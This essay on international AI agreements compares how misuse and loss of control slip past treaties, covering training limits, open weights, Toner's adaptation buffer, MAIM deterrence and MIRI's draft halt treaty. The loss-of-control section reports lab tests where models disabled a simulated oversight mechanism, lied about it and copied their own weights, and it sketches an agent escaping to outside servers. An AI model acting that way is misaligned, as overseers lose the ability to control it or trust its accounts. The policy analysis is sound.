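# Whether AI misuse and loss of control escape international agreements by different routes

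## The two risks and the points where an agreement could stop them

An international agreement on dangerous AI is a set of promises between states about what developers on their territory may build, publish or run. Researchers have drafted many such agreements since 2023. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews these drafts. Among other things, the drafts address the risk that people will use AI to do harm and the risk that people will lose control of AI systems.

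Suppose that thirty states sign a treaty of this kind, and a developer then trains a powerful model that plays a part in serious harm inside one of them. The treaty could have failed to prevent this in several ways. The developer may have worked in a state that never signed. It may have worked in a signatory state and published the model on the internet, where a criminal group on another continent downloaded it. Or it may have run the model only in its own data centre, where the system began to do things that nobody had asked for and that the staff could not stop. The drafters would have to fix a different clause in each case, and possibly bring in different states. The question here is whether misuse and loss of control really do escape agreements by different routes, and so call for different agreements.

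### Misuse and loss of control

The most widely reviewed definitions come from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with over 100 expert contributors and an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its glossary defines malicious use, more commonly called misuse, as "using something, such as an AI system, to intentionally cause harm". In a voice-clone scam, for example, a fraudster copies someone's voice from a recording, telephones a relative and asks for money. Fraudsters have also used voice clones to get company executives to authorise transfers of millions. Using AI for cyberattacks or for help with biological or chemical weapons is a more serious form of misuse.

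The same glossary defines a loss of control scenario as one in which AI systems "come to operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities for this, so the example here is hypothetical. A company gives engineering work to an AI agent (a system that pursues a goal by making plans and using tools such as a web browser). The agent copies itself to rented servers outside the company and keeps running there after staff shut down the original. Researchers have seen parts of this scenario in laboratory tests. When they told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and gave false accounts of it afterwards. In one test, a model copied to a new server what the researchers had presented as its own code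 and weights.

That definition sets a high bar, and a treaty that took effect only after such an event would come too late. It is more useful here to define loss of control more broadly, as an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop or reverse. This includes failures that operators eventually contain, but excludes what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control, in which people rely so heavily on AI for decisions that they gradually lose control without any system evading them.

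They also name three conditions that would have to coincide for a severe loss of control to occur. The system must be able to undermine control, it must tend to use its abilities that way, and its operator must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. Operators have the most influence over the opportunity, because they decide whether the system works with more or less critical equipment, which networks and computers it can reach, and which actions (running code, moving money, opening accounts) it may take without asking.

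The two risks usually differ in intention, but they can overlap. Misuse would lead to loss of control if someone deliberately instructed an AI system to escape supervision, whether out of malice or because they believed people should have less control over such systems.

### Weights, training, serving and release

Both risks concern AI models. A modern AI model is a neural network, a web of simple units that pass numbers to one another through connections. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and the weights largely determine how the model responds to an input. A model's weights are a large file of numbers, which a computer can copy like any other file.

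Training sets those numbers. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The second stage, post-training, refines the model for particular uses and teaches it to refuse harmful requests. It needs less computing than pre-training but more human labour. A training run is usually measured by its total number of arithmetic operations, in FLOP (floating-point operations). A stock of chips is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

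Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model to produce output. One answer takes very little computing compared with a training run, but a company with hundreds of millions of users needs whole data centres to serve them. Newer models that work through intermediate steps before they answer need more computing per question than earlier models.

A developer with a finished model must decide who gets the weights. The weights of a closed model stay on servers the developer controls, and customers send requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can screen those requests, keep logs and cut off a customer. If the developer instead publishes the weights, making the model "open-weight", anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. Such models are also called "open source", a looser term that is often wrong. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point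 out in *Beyond the Binary* that many developers who publish weights keep back the training data and code, so outsiders can use and modify the model but cannot rebuild it.

*Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), a joint paper by experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, describes openness as a spectrum between fully open and fully closed. Between these ends are staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually, and structured access, in which chosen outsiders get limited access for a set purpose. For a treaty, the important dividing line is whether the developer gives others the file itself.

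### Four steps at which an agreement can act

Four steps separate the decision to build a model from the harm, and a state could in principle intervene at any of them.

| Step | Who performs it | What it needs physically | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A few well-funded developers, for the most capable models | Very large numbers of specialised chips, electricity, weeks or months | Yes: a state can halt the run, and a developer can delete a model that nobody else holds |
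| Release or theft of weights | The developer, or someone who takes the file | Storage and an internet connection | No |
| Serving | The developer, for a closed model; anyone with a copy, for an open-weight one | Anything from one computer to many data centres | Yes at a known site; no single switch exists once copies have spread |
| Harmful use | A person or group, or the AI system itself | Depends on the harm: a telephone, a network connection, a laboratory | Rarely, though defenders can limit the damage |

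**Training.** Most of the drafts that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed apply at this stage. They regulate every model trained with more than a set amount of computation, at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. One reason is that models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and more capable models can pose more risk. Another is that computing power is practical to regulate. The reviewers, quoting earlier work, call it "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". An inspector can find the building, an exporter can refuse to sell the chips, and an auditor can count them. A training run that lasts for weeks also leaves time to act. The threshold is only a first filter, because the amount of computation used to train a model is a poor guide to what the model can do. Several drafts therefore add tests for dangerous abilities, and nearly all assume the threshold will be revised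 as developers learn to get the same performance from less computation.

**Release.** Almost no physical requirements remain at this point. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a file down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it or post it elsewhere. The developer also cannot repair faults in copies it does not hold. A user with the weights can cheaply remove the model's refusals by training it a little further on harmful examples. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened the safeguards while adapting a model to a harmless task. Licences forbid certain uses, but Chinese researchers allegedly used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes that the licence prohibited. Leaks and thefts of weights have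 the same effects as a release, though the developer did not plan them.

Bateman and colleagues list two kinds of harm that might follow from publishing weights. Criminals and hostile states could gain a tool, and AI systems could act on their own in ways that neither their makers nor their users intended.

Some of a model's ability can also spread without anyone copying the file. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", which may be a closed model that the developer has only queried. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have refined highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples of a teacher's answers. Distillation spreads existing ability, but it cannot make a student more capable than the best existing teachers.

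**Serving.** A data centre has a physical location and a power supply, so someone can switch it off. An operator who runs a closed model can also filter requests and outputs, confine the system to a sandbox (a sealed-off environment from which it cannot reach the wider internet), or require a person to approve its riskier actions. Switching off the data centre stops the system only if it is running nowhere else, which is why discussions of loss of control pay so much attention to whether a system can copy itself. Each holder of an open-weight model is a separate operator, who needs a machine large enough to run it. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten text-generation models downloaded most from Hugging Face in mid-2025 were about 400 times larger than others.

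Serving also begins before customers have access to a model, because developers use new models inside their own companies. A commentator in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objects to rules that focus on deployment because some of the most serious future risks might come from this internal use. A treaty that required inspections only when models were about to be released to customers would miss these risks.

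**Harmful use.** At this point the model is only one of the things a person needs to cause harm, and the others may be easier to police. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon with a chatbot's help still needs materials, and firms that synthesise DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Banks can question an odd transfer whether or not an AI voice requested it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes measures like these, which reduce the harm from a given spread of AI systems, from measures that affect which systems developers build and how those systems spread. The paper argues that controlling development and spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones.

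In a loss of control, the AI system does the damage itself, without a malicious user, through whatever access its operator gave it. The system can therefore run and cause harm in the same building within the same hour.

### The hypothesis

The simple hypothesis is that misuse escapes an agreement at release and use, while loss of control escapes it at training and large-scale serving.

Someone who wants to do harm with AI doesn't need to train a model. They only need a copy of a capable one, preferably unmonitored, and they can get that once a model is published. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner sets out the standard worry about misuse before arguing against the usual remedy. The worry is that as AI improves at coding and scientific research, it will at some point make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, and that enough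 people would try.

Under the hypothesis, loss of control can happen without anyone publishing the system. A system able to escape its operators' control would presumably be among the most capable of its time, and only a few organisations can train such a system or run it on a large scale. The loss of control would therefore happen inside one of those organisations, either during training or while the system is working for it.

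An agreement's breadth is then separate from its obligations. Its breadth is how many states, and which ones, must take part for it to work. Its obligations are the duties it places on those states and, through them, on developers, such as testing a model, guarding its weights, admitting inspectors or stopping a training run.

For misuse, the hypothesis implies that an agreement needs very broad membership. A single supplier state, meaning one where developers can train and publish a model at the level of concern, can defeat the agreement by staying outside it, because a model published there is available everywhere. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, a collective task whose result depends on the participant who does least. The number of supplier states is also likely to grow, since abilities that only the leading developers can reach today will cost less to reach later. The obligations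 that fit this risk are to test models before publication, bar the publication of weights above some level of danger, protect weights against theft, and build defences in the places where attackers would strike, which may include states with no AI industry.

For loss of control, the implied members are only the few states that host frontier developers or the largest data centres. A state with neither could stay outside without weakening the agreement. The obligations would apply while the developer still holds the system. Inspectors would oversee large training runs, companies would limit what their systems can access and do internally, operators would have to show that they can shut a system down, and some authority could order a pause. An agreement on misuse would thus have a fixed-capability target, which means keeping a set level of ability from spreading, however old it becomes. An agreement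 on loss of control would have a frontier target, which covers only the most capable systems of the day.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a single treaty for both risks. Developers above one computing threshold would submit to audits of their models, information security and governance, and an international network of AI safety institutes could halt development if it found the risks unacceptable. If the hypothesis is right, each risk would need its own agreement, because different states would have to join. For example, a middle-sized state might have one good laboratory and enough chips to match last year's leading models, but no prospect of matching this year's. An agreement on misuse could fail if that state didn't sign, while one on loss of control could leave it out.

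## The case for separate arrangements

States like that one will become more common if it keeps getting cheaper to match last year's models. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses this fall in cost in a 2025 essay to argue mainly against trying to keep dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands indefinitely. She also gives the clearest reason for handling misuse and loss of control separately. Restrictions against misuse have to cover AI that gets cheaper every year, while the most advanced systems, which need their own restrictions, are getting more expensive.

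### Two costs that move in opposite directions

Toner accepts most of the standard worry about misuse, including the claim that present defences wouldn't reliably stop attacks. But she rejects the usual conclusion that only a strict nonproliferation regime, one that stops access from spreading, can manage the danger.

Her argument starts from the cost of training the world's best model, which keeps rising because each new leader takes more computing power and other inputs than the last. But the cost of matching an earlier model falls steeply over time. She writes that a task that once required a world-class computing cluster often becomes possible on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop within a couple of years.

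A government that wants to know how close developers are to human-level AI has a frontier target, so it can watch the few largest projects. The rising cost of joining them helps keep their number small. A government worried about misuse has a fixed-capability target. If a model can guide a novice through engineering smallpox in a garage or hacking the US power grid, it remains useful to an attacker even after better models appear. To prevent the attack by restricting access, the government must restrict every model above that level, including those that small companies and eventually hobbyists can afford to build. Each year it has more developers to watch, more chips to track, and a greater chance of missing one. She therefore expects such a regime to become both more invasive and less effective.

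She illustrates this with uranium. Suppose technical progress kept reducing how much uranium a small nuclear weapon needed and how far engineers had to enrich it (the difficult industrial process that makes uranium usable in a bomb). At first, inspectors could track large shipments and watch the advanced enrichment plants. Later they would have to track small shipments and simpler equipment. Eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear technology has not developed this way, but AI has.

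AI is even harder to contain than the comparison suggests, because model weights, unlike uranium, can be copied. A single publication of weights can therefore end a nonproliferation regime before training costs have fallen at all. But the comparison also shows why guarding the weights isn't enough, since even if no developer ever published or lost them, others could eventually afford to train an equally capable model.

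Some people object that the frontier matters for misuse too, because defenders with the newest model can beat attackers who have an older one. On this view, an old model becomes less dangerous as defences improve, so the capability level that states need to restrict would rise over time. Toner thinks this will work to some extent in some cases. But someone still has to use the newer model for defence, and she includes that in her own remedy.

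### The adaptation buffer

Toner disagrees with the many supporters of open models who think the argument can end once they have shown that nonproliferation would be draconian and ineffective. She argues that the danger of an attack would remain. Her alternative is for governments and companies to prepare during the time before a dangerous capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, when they know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do.

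The buffer is any warning researchers have before the first model with the capability exists, plus the time from then until such a model is widely available. If researchers can see a capability coming six months ahead, and it becomes widely available seven months after it first appears, defenders have thirteen months.

She would lengthen both periods. Limited and temporary restrictions can delay wide availability, and she values the current pattern, in which developers keep their newest models private and open equivalents follow months or years later. With better forecasting, preparation can begin earlier. She points to uplift trials, in which AI companies test how much their models help people with the work of making biological weapons. In 2025 OpenAI reported that several of its evaluations put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. She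 concluded that the buffer for this capability had already begun and that work on defences should start.

Only some of the defences she lists use AI. Governments could teach operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure what attacks to expect and help them rework their security. They could encourage software firms to build the newest models' cyber abilities into widely used defensive products before attackers get those abilities. Against biological attacks, they could screen orders for risky materials, monitor for outbreaks, stockpile protective equipment and fund vaccines that work against many pathogens. She offers these as illustrations and says she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

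In 2026 AI companies began giving selected defenders access to their most capable models for cyber work before wider release, so that the defenders could find and repair weaknesses in software first. Lawfare likens this practice, called managed access, to an adaptation buffer and names two drawbacks. It can delay the benefits of a new model, including life-saving ones. It also makes the developer's claims harder to check, such as Anthropic's claims about how significant its Mythos model was for hacking.

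The requirements for an agreement on misuse depend on the remedy. One supplier state outside the agreement can defeat an attempt to withhold a capability from everyone. Preparation is less vulnerable to this, because a hospital that has repaired its software is safer whatever other states do. Toner emphasises that local governments, companies and individuals can do much of the work without extensive international coordination. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* supports her, arguing that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society.

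Her remedy still depends partly on other states. A pathogen released in a country without screening can cross borders, and the delay that gives defenders time lasts only as long as every supplier state holds back. But an early defection would only shorten that delay, whereas it would defeat the purpose of a permanent ban.

### Why the argument stops short of loss of control

Toner says her essay isn't about loss of control. People have long experience of technologies that put stronger tools into the hands of criminals and hostile groups, and societies have usually adapted. Bernardi and colleagues say the same of new technologies in general. No one has experience of machines smarter and more capable than people, and Toner is much less confident that adaptation would work against them.

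She also thinks that some controls which fail against misuse could work for frontier models. Export controls are useless for stopping someone from assembling eight chips in a basement, but they are a far more realistic way to limit how many organisations can build frontier training clusters, which may contain hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. She also doubts that controls built into a chip's firmware, the basic software that runs the hardware, would stop terrorists. With much more technical work, though, she thinks they could help the United States and China verify an agreement on advanced AI.

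Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Together these arguments suggest that an agreement on frontier systems could rely on chip controls for enforcement, but that an agreement on misuse could not do so for long. They don't show that limiting the number of frontier developers would prevent a loss of control, because one of the remaining developers could still lose control of its system.

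### "Superintelligence Strategy"

The policy that Toner attacks comes from "Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They too divide the problem in two, with one strategy for great powers that try to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks) and another for terrorists and other rogue actors.

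*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterrence for the great powers. It argues that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance, and that a rival that lost control of its AI would endanger every other state too. States therefore have reason to sabotage a threatening project, whether by covertly spoiling a training run, launching a cyberattack or physically attacking a data centre. If every great power expects this response, none will dare to pursue such a project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

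MAIM is closer to a standoff than a treaty, but its proponents want states to stabilise it by cooperating in some ways. Governments would tell each other which actions would provoke which responses, place AI data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them to keep the standoff stable. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers critics by arguing that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so the useful task is to make those threats stable.

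*Against racing to AGI* (2025) discusses deterrence as a promising alternative to a race, but warns that it could lead to war. Hendrycks and his co-authors treat missile strikes as a last resort, after covert sabotage and cyberattacks. If developers made their projects very resistant to the milder methods, a state could keep its threat credible only with missiles, and using them could lead to nuclear escalation.

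For rogue actors, the same authors propose nonproliferation, which has three parts. Compute security means tracking advanced chips to keep them from these groups. Information security means protecting the weights of models that someone could misuse. AI safeguards are technical measures that make a model less likely to help with an attack. As Toner notes, the authors say explicitly that this part of the strategy is about malicious actors, not about staying ahead of other great powers.

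Separating deterrence from nonproliferation makes practical sense. A threat of sabotage can influence a government with data centres to lose, but it has little effect on a terrorist group running a downloaded model on a few rented machines. Deterrence also involves only the states that could build superintelligence or credibly disrupt someone else's attempt, while nonproliferation has to reach every country through which chips could be smuggled or from which a developer could publish weights.

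Nonproliferation and deterrence can conflict, however. Strong security around a data centre protects the weights from theft, but it may also keep out the foreign saboteurs on whom deterrence depends. The warning about missiles therefore applies especially to a state that carries out nonproliferation well. Deterrence is also limited against loss of control, because a rival can sabotage a project only if it recognises the danger in time, and a system may slip from its operators' control before even they notice.

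### Where the two positions part

Both sides think AI could help terrorists carry out catastrophic attacks, and they treat that problem separately from competition over the most advanced systems. They disagree about whether states can permanently hold back a fixed level of AI capability, so they would use the same tools differently.

| Point | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Toner |
|---|---|---|
| How long to keep misusable models from spreading | Indefinitely | Long enough to build defences |
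| Main protection against terrorist misuse | Tracked chips, guarded weights and safeguards in models | A more resilient society, with restrictions only to gain time |
| Best use of chip controls | Keeping chips from rogue actors | Limiting who can build frontier clusters, and perhaps verifying agreements |
| Treatment of the most advanced systems | Deterrence by threat of sabotage | Outside her argument, though she finds some controls promising |

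Supporters of compute security have a partial answer to the falling cost of training. Someone who obtains the weights of a capable model still needs chips to run it, and a great many to run thousands of copies at once. Tracking chips could therefore limit large automated operations even after the weights have spread. It does much less to stop a person who wants instructions for a weapon and some help with mistakes in the laboratory, because a few conversations take very little computing. That person is central to the fear of biological misuse, so Toner has the stronger argument on this form of misuse.

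The camps may disagree less than their public statements suggest. When Toner presses advocates of nonproliferation, she often finds that they worry at least as much about AI systems taking control as about terrorists. They also expect such rapid progress that restrictions would matter only briefly. In practice they want a delay of a year or two before open release, better protection against Chinese theft of US models, and time for defenders to prepare, which is close to her own position. She suspects that they talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable than talk of an AI takeover. Listeners therefore hear a case for permanent and intrusive control of everyone's computers. This confusion would make a treaty harder to defend, because negotiators who cited terrorists to justify a short pause at the frontier would invite the objection that such a pause cannot stop them.

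### Loss of control as a frontier developers' problem

Neither position explains why a loss of control would begin with a frontier developer rather than with someone who has downloaded an open model. Many researchers who work on keeping AI under control appear to think it would, though the evidence that this view is common comes largely from informal conversations.

The case for separate arrangements starts from the premises that only a very capable system could escape its operators and stay free, and that the best closed models will remain well ahead of the best open ones. According to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the lead is about six months and will probably last, as it has for several years. If both premises hold, the first system able to escape will be one whose weights a company has kept private.

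The other steps are about why the lead would make open models safer. Developers would see the warning signs in their own systems first, recognise them as serious and report them. Other developers would then withhold the weights of similarly capable models, or governments would make them do so, before an open model reached the dangerous level. If an uncontrolled open model appeared anyway, stronger models still under control, with more computing power, could help defend against it.

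The last step depends on the leading companies keeping control of their own systems. *Open Questions On Open Weights* says that nobody yet knows how to align AI, that is, how to make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. It argues that if the large companies solved this problem, open models would pose only a limited threat of takeover. As long as they haven't, the most capable systems are also the least understood, which is another reason to begin with the companies that hold them.

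The same post reports that most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral on open-weight models. A few have proposed policies that would leave no room for such models, but they present this as an unwanted side effect. This is roughly what one would expect if these organisations think the main danger lies inside the leading companies, although they may be keeping quiet out of political caution.

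If the view is right, an agreement among the few states that host those companies would need to get warnings from them quickly, because the argument depends on someone acting before the lead runs out. Critics doubt that companies would report warning signs promptly or that others would hold back in response. If a company with a six-month lead kept the signs secret for the first four months, only two months would be left to act.

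### If the buffer is too short

Treating misuse separately also depends on having enough time. Toner concedes that adaptation may fail if AI advances very fast. Several new forms of misuse could arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption, geopolitical turmoil and possibly the loss of control of superintelligent systems. She thinks society's chances would be poor in that case. Even a single threat could do great damage if the buffer were very short or the defences very hard to build.

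Events in 2026 have made this concession more important. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites a UK government assessment that AI cyber capabilities double every four months, down from eight. It also cites an estimate that Chinese models, which include the leading open-weight ones, are seven months behind American models. At that rate, the leading models' cyber capabilities would more than triple in the seven months Chinese developers took to match today's level. Defenders would be warned of a new set of attacks while still preparing for the previous one.

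Seven months may be enough for a software company to fix a known flaw and distribute the fix. It is very little time to replace old control systems across a national electricity grid, and developing a vaccine that works against many pathogens takes far longer. The buffer will therefore probably run out much sooner for some threats than for others. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was accelerating cyber threats and called for action. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can confine powerful hacking abilities to benign users. If he is right, the buffer for those abilities has nearly run out.

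In some cases there may be no buffer. Toner suggests that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Distillation from a stronger model can already improve weights published long before. Testers who examined such a model at its release would have seen no sign of the ability it later acquired.

The buffer is short because others can match the leading models quickly, which also defeats attempts to hold back a fixed level of ability permanently. Faster progress makes both preparation and nonproliferation harder, so a short buffer is no reason to prefer nonproliferation. Toner therefore still prefers to use whatever time there is to prepare as much as possible, which is persuasive as a choice between the two.

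But states could also slow frontier AI development itself. If the leading developers took longer to reach each new capability, defenders would have more time to deal with the previous one. Slowing them would mean limiting large training runs by the few organisations able to carry them out, and an agreement on loss of control might use the same limits. The case for separate arrangements is therefore strongest when progress is slow enough for societies to adapt to each capability in turn. When progress is faster, protection against misuse also depends on what happens inside the leading companies.

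## The case for one broad agreement

If limits on frontier training would also give defenders more time against misuse, states might do better to negotiate one set of limits instead of two. The most detailed plan for this is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. It contains a complete draft treaty with a commentary on each article. Scher and colleagues worry mainly about loss of control, because they think developers are not on course to solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence. But they point out that a halt would also hold back misuse, mass unemployment and conflict between states, so a government could support it without sharing their main fear.

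*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, an essay by Andrew Dickson (2025) on the forum LessWrong, focuses instead on open-weight models, which he thinks people anywhere in the world could also lose control of. If either argument is right, a small group of frontier states cannot manage loss of control alone.

### Why a halt would have to reach every country

Scher and colleagues think a halt by only a few countries would work only briefly. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped together but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next developer would also catch up, probably in a couple of years. The halt would not necessarily fail as soon as that happened, because nobody knows how much more progress superintelligence would require, but the world's leading developer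 would from then on be one that had never agreed to stop.

The most advanced AI is a frontier target, in Toner's terms, only while the leaders keep advancing. Once they stop, the dangerous level of capability stays fixed and the cost of reaching it falls for everyone else, as it does for a model that can help a novice with smallpox. Under a long halt, the most advanced AI therefore becomes a fixed-capability target, and each year more states have to observe the halt. This is the best argument for a single regime, since it would hold even if no developer ever published any weights.

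How many states an agreement must include depends on how long the halt must last. A one-year pause might need only the two leading states. Scher and colleagues accept that a halt of about five years could reduce the risk substantially, but they don't know how hard alignment is and want states to prepare for a halt of decades. They expect a pact between the United States and China to hold for less than five years without enforcement in other countries.

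The draft also treats a single failure as intolerable. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", and compares one such system to a mass thermonuclear exchange. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining it, and North Korea built them after leaving. By the draft's standard, a superintelligence treaty with four such exceptions would be a failure. Someone who expects the first superintelligence to be controllable has much less reason to demand complete coverage.

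### What the draft would forbid

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Their draft therefore limits computation and chips.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| New training run below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| New training run from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers hand over code and data for review, use only listed techniques, and wait for written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
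| New training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned above 10²³ FLOP |
| Linked chips with more computing power than 16 H100s | Allowed only at declared and monitored sites |

The ban would start below the amount of compute used to train frontier models at the time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The chip limit is meant to cover companies but not hobbyists, since 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to reach the banned level of compute. States would have 120 days to find and register all larger clusters.

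Limits on computation would not work for long by themselves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so inspectors would have to keep lowering the limits until they covered home computers. This is Toner's objection to nonproliferation. To address it, the draft would slow research that makes training more efficient. Members would restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose models, training spread across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

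Enforcing this would mean tracking people as well as machines. The authors estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. Governments could interview them, monitor where they work and place auditors in certain organisations. The authors concede that a small group pursuing a quite different approach to AI, on ordinary hardware, would be much harder to find.

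Nearly every state would have duties under the agreement, but the United States and China would control it. At first, they would be the only members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs inspections. Other states could suggest amendments but not vote on them. The plan needs countries such as Brazil and India to take part, but joining would be a large concession, because they would give up large training runs under rules that the United States and China could change without their consent.

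The same voting rule makes it harder to inspect the two leading countries. The whole council must consent to a surprise visit to a suspected secret site, so either country could block a visit to its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, who would be promised asylum under the draft.

### When a model is dangerous to run

Scher and colleagues say that stopping training protects people only if states act before a dangerous model exists. If a finished model could cause a catastrophe just by being run, states would have to control the running of models as well as their training. The same would be true if a model could do much of the work of AI research, because it might find efficient methods that made up for the limits on hardware.

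Controls on serving would be more invasive than controls on training. With the methods of 2025, training requires much faster connections between chips than serving does, so an inspector could fit slow cables that let a data centre run old models but not train new ones, without reading anyone's work. But slow cables don't help inspectors tell whether a model is designing a drug or a pathogen. For that, someone would have to examine the requests or the output at every large data centre that serves customers. Scher and colleagues warn that checking for dangerous use could become impossible if models grow much more capable before an agreement begins.

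A requirement of this kind would bring in more states. Countries that host data centres but don't train models would be very important because a dangerous model could run there, even though they hardly matter to a ban on frontier training.

In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer just by being run. Later evidence weighs against that judgment. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes a new version of Locus, software from the start-up Intology that turns language models into AI researchers. Locus was tested on PostTrainBench, which measures how far an AI system can improve an open-weight model beyond its starting performance. It scored 44.7%, ahead of the frontier agents in the comparison, and with a huge amount of computing it also beat the human baseline. Refining an existing model is only one part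 of AI research, and a benchmark is an easier setting than a laboratory. But Scher and colleagues thought this kind of work would make controls on training insufficient.

### Models already published and states that stay outside

The draft largely accepts the models that developers have already released. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues write that states cannot feasibly stop people from using these models, but could stop people from modifying them on a large scale. The draft therefore sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training.

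None of the draft's fifteen articles forbids a developer from publishing the weights of a model trained within the limits. The draft relies on those limits to keep new models harmless. A separate list of steps that governments could take at once includes an agreement between the United States and China on standards for open-weight models that might help with biological or similar weapons. The treaty would therefore reduce misuse of models not yet built, but it would do little about a criminal who already has a capable one. Every strong model published before the treaty takes effect makes this gap larger.

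For states outside the agreement, the plan relies mainly on denying them chips. In a companion post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that partial adoption is "not a deal-breaker". This is consistent with the claim that a halt must extend to all countries if the halt can also bind countries that don't sign. US companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that etch the most advanced ones, and three Korean and American firms make most of the special memory they need. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could refuse to supply anyone else, and outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

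Members would get access to the coalition's computing for approved uses, and poorer members would get help with the costs. Outsiders would face bans on their AI services and, if necessary, economic sanctions. The MIRI Technical Governance Team consider it vital that states with very large numbers of chips join, but they also admit that every state outside the agreement adds to the cost of monitoring and offers a refuge to researchers who want to continue their work. Over many years, research in such states could cancel the coalition's advantage in chips.

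Members could back these measures with force. If a state or company, inside or outside the treaty, were about to build superintelligence, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, and it could still face attack afterwards. This resembles the deterrence that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose and carries the same danger of war, but a treaty would define the forbidden conduct in advance and a council would review each attack.

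Denying chips and threatening data centres could work against a project that needs thousands of chips in one place, but would do little about a model that people have already downloaded. The draft permits unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100s, which have enough memory to run a model with 405 billion weights, the size of Meta's largest Llama 3 model. So if a published model could escape human control, the regime would fail to cover a large part of the danger it is meant to prevent.

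### Loss of control outside the leading companies

Dickson wrote his essay in early 2025, about a month after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model close to the frontier. He observed that research on controlling AI generally assumes an operator who wants to stay in control and will take at least basic precautions, but someone who downloads a model may take none. In April 2023 an anonymous programmer set up an AI agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It did no serious damage, but Dickson expects people to try any use of agents that becomes possible, however reckless.

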